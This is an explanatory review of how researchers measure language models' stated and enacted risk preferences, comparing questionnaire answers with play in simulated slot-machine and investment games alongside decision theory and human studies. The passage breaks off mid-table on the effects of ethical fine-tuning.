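# Stated and enacted risk preferences of language-model agents in repeated gambling

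## What are stated and enacted risk preferences?

A risk preference is a tendency to favour or avoid options whose outcomes are uncertain. Economists and psychologists measure it in people with questionnaires and gambles, and researchers now use the same methods with large language models. A model's *stated* risk preference is the one it reports when asked how much risk it likes. Its *enacted* risk preference is the one implied by its choices when it plays a game of chance for many rounds with a changing balance. The two can differ.

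Researchers have measured both stated and enacted risk preferences in Gemma 2 9B, a small model that Google released in 2024. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, gave it and eleven other models the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), a list of 50 activities such as moving to a new city. Respondents rate how likely they are to do each, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 5 ("extremely likely"). Total scores can range from 20 to 100, and Gemma's 39.2 was the second most cautious of the twelve. Its average answer was almost exactly "unlikely". Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave a version of the same model $100 to play a simulated slot machine that returns an average of 90 cents for each dollar staked. When the rules fixed every stake at $10 (fixed betting), Gemma never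 went bankrupt in 1,600 games. When it chose its own stakes (variable betting), it staked an average of $182 per game and lost everything in 5.4% of games.

Gemma was cautious relative to the other models in the slot-machine study, with the lowest bankruptcy rate of the six when models could choose their bets. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which had a more risk-seeking score of 52.0 on the questionnaire, went bankrupt in 21.3% of such games. Gemma was therefore the more cautious of the two in both its answers and its play. But a cautious player who knew the odds would have kept the $100, and by that standard Gemma's play does not fit its answers. The comparison is also loose because separate teams ran the two studies and apparently used different versions of Gemma. Zeng and colleagues link to the base version, while Lee and colleagues used the instruction-tuned one.

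Developers have a practical reason to want to know how well a model's questionnaire answers predict its behavior, since a questionnaire is much quicker to run than thousands of games. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, point out that using a model's self-report as a forecast assumes that one disposition underlies both the answer and the behavior. A developer who writes an instruction like "be risk-averse" once and expects it to hold in every task makes the same assumption. If a model's answers and play differ, the model may compute them from different internal representations, or it may express a single representation differently in a rating and in a move. It is also possible that the questionnaire and the game never put the model into comparable states, in which case the difference would result from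 how the preferences were measured.

### Expected value and attitudes to risk

Suppose an agent can choose between $10 for certain and a coin toss that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails. The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The toss therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10, the same as the sure payment. The agent is risk-averse if it prefers the $10, risk-seeking if it prefers the toss, and risk-neutral if it is indifferent between them.

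The test works because the two options have the same expected value. If heads paid $30, the toss would be worth $15 on average, and an agent that chose it might be risk-seeking, risk-neutral or only mildly risk-averse. A $10 bet on the slot machine returns $30 with probability 0.3, or $9 on average, so a risk-averse or risk-neutral agent that knew the odds and cared only about money would not play. Continued betting could come from risk-seeking, a wrong belief about the odds, or a prompt that the model takes as a request to play.

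Studies of models do not always keep to these definitions. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) asked 50 models directly whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, defining each term in the prompt. They defined risk-loving and risk-neutral in terms of options with equal expected value, but described a risk-averse agent as one that tends to prefer safer outcomes even if the risky option has a higher expected value. This is stricter than the ordinary definition. An agent that takes the sure $10 over the original toss, but switches as soon as heads pays $22, is risk-averse on the ordinary definition but fits the prompt's wording only loosely.

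### How a language model plays a game

A language model on its own turns text into text. It becomes an agent when a program connects its replies to an environment, which has a state that the replies can change. In Lee and colleagues' slot machine task, the prompt describes a casino setting, lists the starting funds, current balance and history of earlier rounds, and lets the model either bet an amount within a given range or stop. Some versions also give the win rate and the payout. The program extracts the move from the model's reply, draws a win or a loss at random, updates the balance, adds a line to the history and sends the new prompt. This repeats until the model stops or runs out of money.

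One of their sample prompts shows a game in progress. The model has won once and then lost four times in a row, and its balance has dropped from $120 to $55. It can now bet anything from $5 to $55, or leave. Its last stake was $15, which is 12.5% of the peak balance but 27% of the current one. This is why researchers often look at the bet-to-balance ratio, the stake divided by the money held before the round, as well as the stake itself.

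The program that extracts a model's move from its reply can record the wrong one. Lee and colleagues ran an investment game on the same kind of loop, and many replies from two GPT models hit their length limit before reaching a final decision. The program then recorded the last option the reply had mentioned. By this count, the two models took the riskiest gamble in 45% and 36% of decisions when the prompt did not ask them to set a goal. Among replies that ended in an explicit decision, the share was about 5%. Lee and colleagues therefore trust the direction of these models' results on this measure, but not the exact percentages.

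A session is one conversation, in which each reply can draw on everything that came before it. If a researcher runs the questionnaire and the game in one session, a model that has described itself as cautious can still read that statement when it bets. Agreement between the two may then mean only that the model is staying consistent with its earlier words. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with separate sessions, which used the same settings and opening instructions but started the game in a new conversation with no record of the questionnaire answers. They regard separate sessions as the relevant test for deployed systems, because a model's statements about itself and its later actions rarely occur in the same conversation.

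A model's answers also depend partly on chance. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the program draws one. A setting called sampling temperature controls how random the draw is, and raising it gives less likely continuations a greater chance. The same prompt can therefore produce a $10 bet on one run and a decision to stop on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of a model's risk preferences.

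Researchers deal with this mostly by repetition. Ouyang and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. Zeng and colleagues repeated DOSPERT five times, and GPT-4o mini's total stayed between 50.8 and 53.6. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 0.9. For the slot machine, Lee and colleagues reran part of the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at four temperatures. The model still went bankrupt far more often when it could choose its stakes than when they were fixed, so the choice of temperature does not explain the difference for that model.

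### Four measurements under one name

The broadest measurement is a general self-rating. Ouyang and colleagues asked models to rate how willing they were to take risks "in general" on a scale from 0 to 10. Personality inventories contain similar items, such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious".

DOSPERT is more specific because it covers individual activities, but it too yields a self-description. Respondents also rate how likely they are to do each activity, which is not quite the same as how much they like risk. The human study *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) separated the two by having people rate how much risks in each area of life attracted them. With a language model, nobody can also check the ratings against what it did, because models don't take up dangerous sports or move to new cities.

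An intention is tied to a specific task. Kocielnik and colleagues used the Columbia Card Task, in which the player decides how many cards to turn over and each card may bring a gain or a loss. One of their items reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". The format comes from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an act from a person's intention to perform that act in a particular setting. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while correlations for broad personality traits rarely exceed 0.20. If a researcher gives a model only a general self-rating and finds no link with its play, the choice of questionnaire may therefore be the reason.

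Researchers can infer an agent's attitude to risk without asking it to describe itself. They give it the outcomes and probabilities of several gambles and see which one it picks. Ouyang and colleagues used one such test, taken from the economists Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman. It has six options, A to F, each with two equally likely payoffs. Option A pays 28 either way. From A to E, the two payoffs move further apart and the expected value rises in steps to 36, with E paying 12 or 60. Option F pays 2 or 70, and its expected value is also 36. An agent that picks F over E is risk-seeking, because it accepts a wider spread for no gain on average. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between E and F, and an agent that picks A or B gives up expected value for less risk.

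The remaining measurement uses a series of moves, as in the slot-machine games, where each move changes a balance or score and therefore the situation in which the agent makes its next move. The evidence is the pattern over many rounds in how much the agent bets, whether it bets more after a loss, and when it quits. Only this pattern counts as an enacted preference, while self-ratings, intentions and choices between described gambles count as stated preferences.

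Described gambles are the borderline case. Economists usually class them as behaviour, because a person who chooses between lotteries for real money does more than state a preference. A model that picks an option receives nothing, and no further round follows, so its pick is closer to an answer about what it would do. Ouyang and colleagues describe their own tasks as static, one-period experiments. The dollars in a simulated slot machine are also imaginary, but a lost stake reduces what the model can bet next. In the investment game of Lee and colleagues, the prompt includes every probability, as it does in a described gamble, but the game still belongs with enacted preferences because each investment comes out of a running balance.

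### What the same comparison looks like in people

Stated and enacted risk preferences agree poorly in people, too. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, had 1,507 healthy adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day on 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were self-report scales, including those of DOSPERT. Nine came from behavioural tasks, such as the Columbia Card Task and several kinds of lottery, most of which had real money at stake. The other eight recorded actual risky habits such as drinking and smoking.

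The questionnaires correlated moderately with one another (mean correlation 0.20). The behavioural tasks hardly correlated with one another (0.08), and even less with the questionnaires (0.06). When Frey and colleagues ranked all participants on each task and averaged the ranks, the result was close to what random ranking would have produced, so a person who took more risks in one task was hardly more likely to do so in another. The risky habits correlated more with the questionnaires (0.13) than with the tasks (0.03), which is some evidence against the view that only paid choices reveal what people want.

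Part of this could be noise, since two unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly even if they capture the same thing. When 109 of the participants came back after six months, their questionnaire scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.68 on average, and their behavioural scores at only 0.46. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025), which pooled data on 358 measures, also found behavioural measures much less stable than self-reports. Frey and colleagues corrected for this unreliability, which raised the correlations but did not close the gap between questionnaires and games.

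One group of behavioural measures, the choices between described lotteries, did share a common factor, but it was largely unrelated to the questionnaires. People who were better with numbers took slightly more risk in these choices. A model's answer to a described gamble, the borderline case above, may be a stated preference, but the human data give no reason to expect it to match a self-rating.

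Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer different questionnaires consistently because they draw on the same memories of risks they have taken, while in each game they construct a preference on the spot, prompted by its format and framing. The explanation for games applies fairly easily to language models, since their output also depends on how a task is presented, but the explanation for questionnaires does not, at least not directly, because a model has no personal history of risks to recall. If a model's questionnaire answers are consistent with one another, the consistency must have some other source, perhaps the way cautious and bold people describe themselves in its training text.

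A gap between what a model says about risk and how it bets is therefore not by itself peculiar to machines. But the human figures come from comparing people with one another. A correlation near zero means that people who describe themselves as bolder do not reliably bet more, not that any one of them acted against their word. Studies of models often compare a handful of systems, or one system under many settings, so their correlations do not measure the same thing as the 0.06 reported by Frey and colleagues. Correlations also cannot show whether a particular model's bets contradict its own answer.

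## When does a series of bets contradict a stated preference?

A series of bets contradicts a stated preference if an agent with that preference would not have made them. An agent that says "I am risk-averse" hasn't specified stakes or rounds, so economists use expected utility theory to work out which bets the preference allows. A utility function u assigns a number to every amount of money an agent might end up with, and the agent chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. More money always has higher utility. Each extra dollar adds the same amount of utility for a risk-neutral agent, but less than the one before for a risk-averse agent. The risk-averse agent's u is therefore concave, meaning that its curve flattens as wealth grows.

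### Why a risk-averse player leaves the slot machine alone

In Lee and colleagues' slot machine, a player with W dollars who stakes s ends the round with W + 2s with probability 0.3, and with W − s with probability 0.7. The average is W − 0.1s. If u is concave or a straight line, the average utility of a gamble cannot exceed the utility of its average outcome (Jensen's inequality). Therefore

0.3 × u(W + 2s) + 0.7 × u(W − s) ≤ u(W − 0.1s) < u(W).

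The last step holds because more money is better. Whatever the stake, the player does better by keeping the money.

The average final balance equals the starting balance minus 10% of the average total staked, however the player sizes the bets and whenever the player quits. Any plan that includes a bet therefore leaves less than $100 on average. Jensen's inequality applies to the final balance as it did to one round, so a risk-neutral or risk-averse expected-utility maximiser who knows the odds never bets.

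The proof assumes that the player knows the odds and cares only about money. Only some of Lee and colleagues' prompts give the odds. People often care about more than money, and may accept a loss because they enjoy playing. A person who staked $182 per game, Gemma's average total, would lose about $18 per game on average.

### How much to stake on a favourable bet

Mild and strong risk aversion both lead to a stake of zero on the slot machine, so a favourable bet is needed to tell them apart. Suppose a bet wins 60% of the time and pays even money, so that a $10 stake either wins or loses $10. Each dollar staked then gains 20 cents on average. A risk-neutral player stakes the whole balance, while a risk-averse player stakes a part of it that depends on how sharply u bends.

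Economists often measure the bend by relative risk aversion, −w × u″(w)/u′(w). This is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when wealth w rises by 1%. Under constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), it is the same number, γ, at every level of wealth. The functions with this property are

u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(w) = ln w when γ = 1.

A γ of zero means risk neutrality, and higher values mean more aversion to risk. If the player stakes a fraction f of wealth, expected utility is 0.6 × u(w(1 + f)) + 0.4 × u(w(1 − f)). Setting its derivative with respect to f to zero gives

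0.6 × (1 + f)^(−γ) = 0.4 × (1 − f)^(−γ),

and solving for f gives

f = (1.5^(1/γ) − 1) / (1.5^(1/γ) + 1).

For log utility (γ = 1), the fraction is 0.5/2.5, or 20% of wealth. At γ = 2 it is 10.1%, and at γ = 5 about 4%. Wealth cancels out of the equation, so the fraction does not depend on how rich the player is. It is also the same in every round, because the rounds are independent and earlier results affect later bets only by changing the balance.

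Gamblers call the log case the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in the 1950s as the way to make a bankroll grow fastest. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, apply it to this bet. A player with $25 stakes 20%, or $5, then $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. The paper notes that log utility implies more risk tolerance than most people show, so a cautious player should stake less than 20%.

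They also let 61 people, mostly finance students and young finance professionals, play the game for half an hour with $25 of real money and a maximum payout of $250. A constant stake of between 10% and 20% would have reached the maximum about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Yet the average stake was 15% of the balance, less than the Kelly fraction. Players bet too little and then far too much, and 18 of them bet everything on a single flip. An average bet-to-balance ratio can therefore look cautious even when many players in the group go bust.

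### What a higher ratio after a loss can mean

A CRRA player who stakes $20 out of $100 and loses will stake $16 out of the remaining $80. If the player stakes $20 again, the stake rises from 20% to 25% of the player's money, which is inconsistent with any constant γ. By this standard, keeping the same dollar stake after a loss counts as taking more risk.

CRRA is only one kind of risk aversion. Two other concave utility functions produce the same first stake on the 60% bet but different later stakes. With exponential utility, u(w) = −e^(−aw), the best stake is ln(1.5)/(2a), which is the same dollar amount at any balance. With quadratic utility, u(w) = −(200 − w)², the player has no use for money beyond $200, and the best stake is 20% of the difference between $200 and the current balance.

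| Utility function | Stake at $100 | Stake at $80, after a loss | Stake at $120, after a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (CRRA, γ = 1) | $20 (20%) | $16 (20%) | $24 (20%) |
| Exponential | $20 (20%) | $20 (25%) | $20 (17%) |
| Quadratic, up to $200 | $20 (20%) | $24 (30%) | $16 (13%) |

All three players are risk-averse and keep the same preferences throughout the game. But the quadratic player bets more dollars after a loss, which looks like loss chasing in a log of the game. A rising ratio therefore contradicts a statement such as "I always risk the same share of what I have", but not "I am risk-averse".

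Money outside the game has a similar effect. A player with log utility who has $100 in the game and another $100 at home should, in a single round, stake 20% of the total, or $40. After a loss, the total is $160 and the stake is $32, but only $60 remains in the game, so the stake has risen from 40% to 53% of the game balance. Haghani and Dewey point out that their players surely did not regard $25 as all they owned. A language model has no savings outside the game, so the balance in the prompt is the natural measure of its wealth, though this is an assumption that can't be checked.

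The ratio of stake to balance can also rise without a decision to bet more. When the rules fix the stake at $10, a loss that lowers the balance from $100 to $90 raises the ratio from 10% to 11.1%. Lee and colleagues measure loss chasing by the average relative increase in this ratio after a loss. Because the ratio can rise even when the stake is fixed, they treat the measure as one of exposure to risk, not of deliberately larger bets.

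A concave utility function can explain why stakes vary in a favourable game, but it cannot explain any bet in an unfavourable one, such as the slot machine, if the player knows the odds. The exponential and quadratic players would not bet there, and neither would a risk-averse player with money at home.

### When large bets make sense

A player can go bankrupt without having been irrational. Suppose someone has $100, needs $200, and has no use for any smaller sum. Keeping the $100 guarantees failure, so the rational choice is to bet in whatever way gives the best chance of reaching $200.

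Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage showed that, for a large class of unfavourable games, the best strategy for reaching a goal is bold play, which means staking just enough to reach the goal with one win, or everything if the balance is too small for that. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) sets out their result. The result covers games that pay more than even money, including this slot machine. A bet that pays two dollars of profit per dollar staked is unfavourable if it wins less than a third of the time, and this one wins 30% of the time.

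From $100, the bold stake is $50, since a win adds $100. If the player loses, the remaining $50 is too little to reach $200 in one bet, so the player stakes all of it. A win brings the balance to $150. The player then stakes $25, followed by $37.50 and $56.25 if the previous bets lose, each just enough to reach $200 with a win. The chance of eventually reaching $200 is about 0.70 from $150, so from the start it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.70, or about 0.447. A player who makes repeated $10 bets until the balance reaches $200 or zero has a 0.255 chance of reaching $200.

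The difference comes from the total amount each player stakes, because every dollar staked costs 10 cents on average. Bold play stakes about $106 in total on average, and the $10 bets about $480. Small bets expose the player to the house's advantage for longer, even though they feel careful. Bets can also be too large. Someone who stakes the whole $100 at once succeeds only 30% of the time, because a win overshoots the goal and a loss ends the game.

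Bold play thus ends in bankruptcy 55% of the time, and it shows every outward sign of loss chasing even though the player's aim never changes. The ratio rises from 50% to 100% after the first loss. On the path from $150, the player raises the stake by 50% after each loss.

Schweinsberg also shows that if an even-money game limits the size of the stake, then for some limits a player can do better by betting slightly less than the bold amount. The slot-machine task's $100 limit under variable betting does not restrict bold play towards $200, which never requires a stake above $67. In a favourable game, the best strategy is to make the smallest possible bets, according to *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011). With the 60% even-money bet, bold play turns $100 into $200 only 60% of the time. A strategy that stakes 10% of the balance, then switches to bold play once the balance reaches $160,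 succeeds in 99.99% of games and takes about 44 rounds.

The player who needs $200 maximises expected utility, but their utility function jumps from 0 to 1 at $200, so it is not concave. This player gives up a sure $100 for a gamble worth $89 on average, which is risk-seeking by definition. Betting large amounts to reach a goal is therefore rational and still conflicts with a general claim to be risk-averse. But if the prompt sets the goal, or tells the model to set one, the stakes may reflect the assigned task more than the model's attitude to risk.

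A goal explains large bets only while the player keeps to it. A player who wanted only $200 has no reason to continue after reaching it. If the player then decides to try for $400, bold play to $200 followed by bold play from $200 to $400 succeeds with probability 0.447 × 0.447, or 0.20, compared with 0.21 for someone who aimed at $400 from the start. Raising the goal midway therefore barely lowers the chance of reaching $400, but it shows that the first goal did not describe what the player wanted, or that the player came to want something else. New information about the machine could justify a change, but a player who already knew the odds learns nothing new about them by winning. Lee and colleagues found that models often raise their profit goals in this way, which the theory of bold play does not justify.

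### Plans that people make and then break

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it plans what to do after each possible outcome and then departs from the plan without having learned anything the plan had not allowed for. Expected-utility maximisers don't do this. They evaluate a plan by adding the expected utility if the first bet wins to the expected utility if it loses, each multiplied by its probability, so the best plan contains the best continuation for each case. After an actual loss, the agent faces the same options, probabilities and utilities as when it planned for a loss, so the same continuation is still the best. A detailed plan is therefore a better standard for judging play than a general self-description, because an observer can tell that a player has broken it without knowing the shape of the player's utility function.

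In *Dynamic Inconsistencies in Gambling and the Role of Feelings* (2007 working paper, final version 2009), Andrade and Iyer offered 135 students two fair bets in a row, each with an even chance of doubling or losing the stake. The students could stake up to 50 chips, worth $5, on each bet, using money they regarded as their own pay. Beforehand, they chose how much to stake on the first bet, and how much to stake on the second if they won the first and if they lost it. They believed these choices were final. Just before each real bet, the experimenters reminded them of their plan and unexpectedly let them change it.

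On average, the students planned to bet 25.4 chips first, then 24.4 after a win or 18.7 after a loss. Those who won the first bet kept to this. Those who lost had planned to bet an average of 19.3 chips next but bet 25.9. About four in ten students changed their second bet from what they had planned, and all but one of those who changed it after a loss raised it.

The losers' second bet was hardly larger than the average first bet of 25.0 chips, but they had intended to cut back. Going by the group averages, their plan would have kept the stake at roughly a quarter of their remaining chips, while their actual bets raised it to about 35%. Without a record of the plan, an observer could not tell whether they had changed their minds or had meant all along to bet about the same amount each time.

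*Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, found a reversal after wins as well. Participants started with $13 and could make up to 26 fair bets of 50 cents each. One group of 99 first set a gain limit and a loss limit at which the computer would stop them for good. Of those who chose to play, 84% set a smaller loss limit than gain limit, with average limits of a $7.99 gain and a $4.20 loss. Heimer and colleagues call this plan to stop early when losing and continue when winning "loss-exit". Another group of 99 played round by round without limits and did the opposite. They were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it. Because chance alone decided who lost that round, the loss must have caused the difference.

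These were two different groups, so the comparison shows that plans and play differ on average, but not that any one person departed from their own plan. A further experiment with 149 people tested whether individuals do. They set limits too, but some could override a limit after reaching it. Of those who could and did reach one, 80.7% took more risk than they had planned. Yet people were as willing to start playing with these soft limits as with binding ones, as if they expected to obey them.

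Heimer and colleagues found the same pattern outside the laboratory, in the records of 187,521 customers of an online broker that required a gain limit and a loss limit for each new position. Loss-exit was the most common strategy, and 46% of traders usually chose it. Traders most often responded to losses by moving the loss limit further away, and to gains by selling before the position reached the gain limit. News seems unlikely to explain these changes, because the median position lasted only 3.6 hours. It could not explain the behavior in the experiments, where the odds were known and fixed.

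### Why losses lead to more gambling

Heimer and colleagues find that cumulative prospect theory, developed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, fits these results best. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of total wealth. Each further dollar of gain matters less than the one before, and so does each further dollar of loss. This makes people cautious when they are ahead and willing to gamble when they are behind. They also give small probabilities too much weight.

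A two-round version of their argument shows how these assumptions produce a broken plan. Suppose that a gain of x dollars has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars the value −x^0.88, and that the player treats a probability of 1/4 as 0.29 and one of 1/2 as 0.42. A single fair bet of $10 is then worth 0.42 × 7.59 − 0.42 × 7.59 = 0, so the player is indifferent to it. Now suppose the player can make a second such bet and plans to do so only after winning the first. The plan yields a gain of $20 with probability 1/4, nothing with probability 1/4, and a loss of $10 with probability 1/2. Its value is 0.29 × 13.96 − 0.42 × 7.59, or about +0.86. The player accepts because the plan offers a large but unlikely win, and the player gives unlikely wins too much weight.

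If the first bet wins, the player can keep $10, worth 7.59, or take an even chance of $20 or nothing, worth 0.42 × 13.96 = 5.86. The large win is no longer unlikely, so it no longer gets extra weight, and the player stops. If the first bet loses, the player can accept a loss of $10, worth −7.59, or take an even chance of losing $20 or breaking even, worth −5.86, so the player gambles. Both choices reverse the plan, even though the value function and the probability weights have not changed.

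This argument comes from Nicholas Barberis's *A Model of Casino Gambling* (2012). In the model, as Hu describes it in *Optimal exit time from casino gambling* (2016), a gambler chooses when to leave a casino and must leave by the fifth period. Barberis compares three types of gambler. Naive gamblers don't foresee that they will want to change their strategy, and keep changing it. Sophisticated gamblers who can commit to their original plan carry it out. Sophisticated gamblers who can't commit take into account what they will do later. He, Hu and colleagues note that, for a wide range of parameters, naive gamblers enter the casino planning to leave after losses but end up leaving after gains.

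Prospect theory can explain too wide a range of behavior. Heimer and colleagues report that Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack showed in 2015 that the gambler it describes keeps playing until bankruptcy, whether winning or losing, when time is continuous and there is no final round. A long losing run is therefore weak evidence for prospect theory in particular. A better test is to compare how players depart from their plans after wins and after losses.

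Prospect theory predicts that people will bet less than planned after a win, but the winners in Andrade and Iyer's study stuck to their plans. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that a win is "due" after a loss, also predicts smaller bets after wins, so it doesn't explain this result either. Andrade and Iyer suggest instead that people who plan calmly underestimate how bad a loss will feel. In a second experiment, with slightly unfavourable odds, losers again bet more than planned (23.3 chips instead of 19.3). When the experimenters told people just before the second bet not to let feelings from the first influence them, losers bet only slightly more than planned (19.9 chips instead of 18.8). The effect of this instruction was only marginally significant, and the instruction may also have prompted people to think about the plan again.

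According to Heimer and colleagues' summary, Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people took more risk after a loss only if the gamble gave them a chance to get back to where they had started. This became known as the break-even effect. The slot machine nearly always gives that chance. It pays two dollars of profit per dollar staked, so a player who is $20 down can recover with a single winning bet of $10. Someone who wanted only to break even would stake half their total loss each time. This is also bold play with the starting balance of $100 as its goal, so the stakes alone would not show whether the player had aimed for $100 from the start or began to want it back after losing.

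Other studies had found less risk-taking after losses. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, reconciles the two sets of results by separating realised losses, which are settled, from paper losses, which could still be reversed. People avoid risk after a realised loss and take more risk after a paper loss. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber repeated the experiment and found more risk-taking after both gains and losses, as long as they were still on paper. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, found the same pattern in individual slot-machine records from a casino, where players took more risk after both gains and losses within a visit. In a simulated slot machine with a running balance, as in a casino visit, nothing is settled until the player stops, so people would probably chase losses more there than in a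 series of separate gambles with a payment after each.

The wording of the choice also affects whether people chase losses. Heimer and colleagues ran the round-by-round game with another 160 people, but after the first round they asked for the most each participant was willing to lose and to gain in total, including what they had already won or lost, instead of asking whether to play on. These two limits determined whether the participant stopped or continued. The answers again followed the loss-exit pattern, and were much the same whether people had just lost or won. People had chased their losses in the ordinary game, which offered identical options. Heimer and colleagues take this as a reason to regard the plan as what people want and the chasing as a mistake.

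## What do language models say about risk?

Researchers ask language models about risk much as they ask people, with self-ratings and described gambles. The answers are all stated preferences. The models in the studies below date from early 2025 or earlier.

### Questionnaires, investments and lotteries

| Instrument | Typical item, paraphrased | Number it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude question | Are you risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse? | Share of answers in each category |
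| DOSPERT | How likely are you to bet a day's income at the horse races? | A total, and a score for each area of life |
| Grable–Lytton scale | How would your best friend describe you as a risk taker? | Points summed over 13 multiple-choice questions |
| Investment question | How much of $10 would you put into an asset that may lose it all? | Amount invested |
| Lottery list | Would you take 8 for certain, or an even chance of 0.5 or 20? | Riskiness of the options chosen, or an estimate of relative risk aversion, γ |

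John Grable and Ruth Lytton designed their scale to measure financial risk tolerance. Its total score combines self-descriptions with responses to hypothetical investments and gambles.

The investment question comes from the economists Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters. In the version Ouyang and colleagues gave to models, the asset has a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning "two and a half times the amount you bet". If that means a profit of $2.50 per dollar, each dollar invested gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent invests all $10. If it means the asset pays back $2.50 in total per dollar, each dollar invested loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral agent invests nothing.

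Even on the favourable reading, the amounts are easy to misjudge. A player with log utility (γ = 1) and no other money would invest only 62 cents. Investing $4 implies a γ of about 0.17, which is close to risk neutrality, even though the amount looks moderate.

### Fifty models, five questions

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng have made the broadest comparison. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), they asked 30 models the attitude question 180 times each. The newest version of the paper, *AI as Decision-Maker*, puts five questions to 50 models, 100 times each. The five are the attitude question, the general self-rating, Eckel and Grossman's six lotteries, the $10 investment, and a division of $100 between a stock-market fund and Treasury bonds.

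Excluding refusals, the most common answer to the attitude question was "risk-averse" for 24 models, "risk-neutral" for 19 and "risk-loving" for five. The other two models had ties. On average, the risk-loving models put $6.83 of the $10 into the risky asset, the risk-neutral ones $4.45 and the risk-averse ones $3.80. The groups overlapped a good deal, though, and individual risk-averse models averaged anywhere from zero to $7.48.

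Ouyang and colleagues tested whether models' declared risk attitudes matched their answers to four other questions, using regressions that controlled for model size, temperature and family. On every question, at least one of the two non-neutral attitudes was associated with a significant difference from risk-neutral models in the expected direction. Both attitudes showed this difference only on the self-rating. The researchers conclude that declared preferences reliably carry over into decisions.

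Many of the individual answers are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Of the 24 models that mostly called themselves risk-averse, 21 rated their willingness to take risks above 5 out of 10. This is not strictly a contradiction, because the midpoint of such a scale doesn't mark risk neutrality. But Zephyr 7B called itself risk-averse in 99% of its answers and also gave the highest average self-rating of all 50 models, 8.11.

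The conflict between self-descriptions and choices is clearer for the models that described themselves as risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agent should pick E or F from the six lotteries, but only five of these 19 models averaged E or higher. GPT-4o described itself as risk-neutral in 99% of its answers, yet its average choice fell between B and C.

Answers that look inconsistent can also come from one preference. Gemma 2 9B always called itself risk-averse and invested nothing in the risky asset, but put 70% of its money into the stock fund. The prompt gave the fund an average return of 9.08% with a standard deviation of 17.93%, and the bonds a return of 4.25%. By a standard approximation that treats the bonds as riskless, an investor with constant relative risk aversion puts this share into the fund:

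(0.0908 − 0.0425) / (γ × 0.1793²) = 1.5/γ.

A 70% share therefore implies a γ of about 2.2. An agent with that γ would put only 28 cents of the $10 into the risky asset and would pick option B, but Gemma usually picked C. Gemma's answers still fit a single, moderately risk-averse agent fairly well. GPT-4o's answers do not, because its 67% share in the fund also implies a γ of about 2.2, while its investment of $3.39 of the $10 implies a γ of 0.2.

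Across all 50 models, the risk a model takes on one question does little to predict the risk it takes on another. Correlations calculated from the published averages are 0.31 between the two investment questions and −0.06 between the $10 investment and the six lotteries. The correlation between the self-rating and the $10 investment is 0.08, or about 0.21 without one model that always rated itself zero. The models' ranking changed much less when Ouyang and colleagues asked the same question with 10 or 100 times as much money. Ranks at the original stakes accounted for between 45% and 95% of the variation in the new ranks.

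### Caution depends on the area of life

A general self-rating may also average very different attitudes to risk. DOSPERT has ten items for each of five areas of life. Zeng and colleagues also scored each area separately, again from 20 to 100.

All twelve models were cautious about ethical risks such as shoplifting, with scores between 20 and 28. Scores for health and safety ranged from 20 to 52, and most models gave bolder answers about social risks (52 to 74) and recreation (52 to 82). Scores varied most in finance, from 36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 80 for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o mini scored 78 for recreation and 32 for health and safety, both far from its total of 52.

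The financial items include spending a day's income on slot machines, which is the closest a questionnaire comes to the simulated slot machine. But the financial score combines this item with others about investing, so it is a poor measure of a model's attitude to gambling.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest DOSPERT total of the twelve models. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, it also invested more of the $10 than any of the other 49 models, $9.56 on average. The two teams may have used different releases. Claude may also have calculated how much to invest, since anyone who reads the bet as favourable and maximises expected value will invest everything. It may have treated the investment as arithmetic and the DOSPERT questions as a request to describe a sensible way to live.

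### What ethical training changes

Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and this training might also make them cautious about money. Ouyang and colleagues found that models ranked as safer on an outside leaderboard gave more cautious answers, but the ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation. To test for a causal effect, they further trained five models on 178 short exchanges, each with a good and a bad reply. In one example, the good reply refuses to explain how to build a bomb and the bad reply gives the instructions.

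Mistral 7B, which had the most to learn, changed most. They trained separate copies on each principle and one on all three:

| Further training | Self-rating (0–10) | Invested, of $10 | Lottery (A = 1, F = 6) | Stock fund (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | $5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 |
| Harmless | 6.27 | $3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 |
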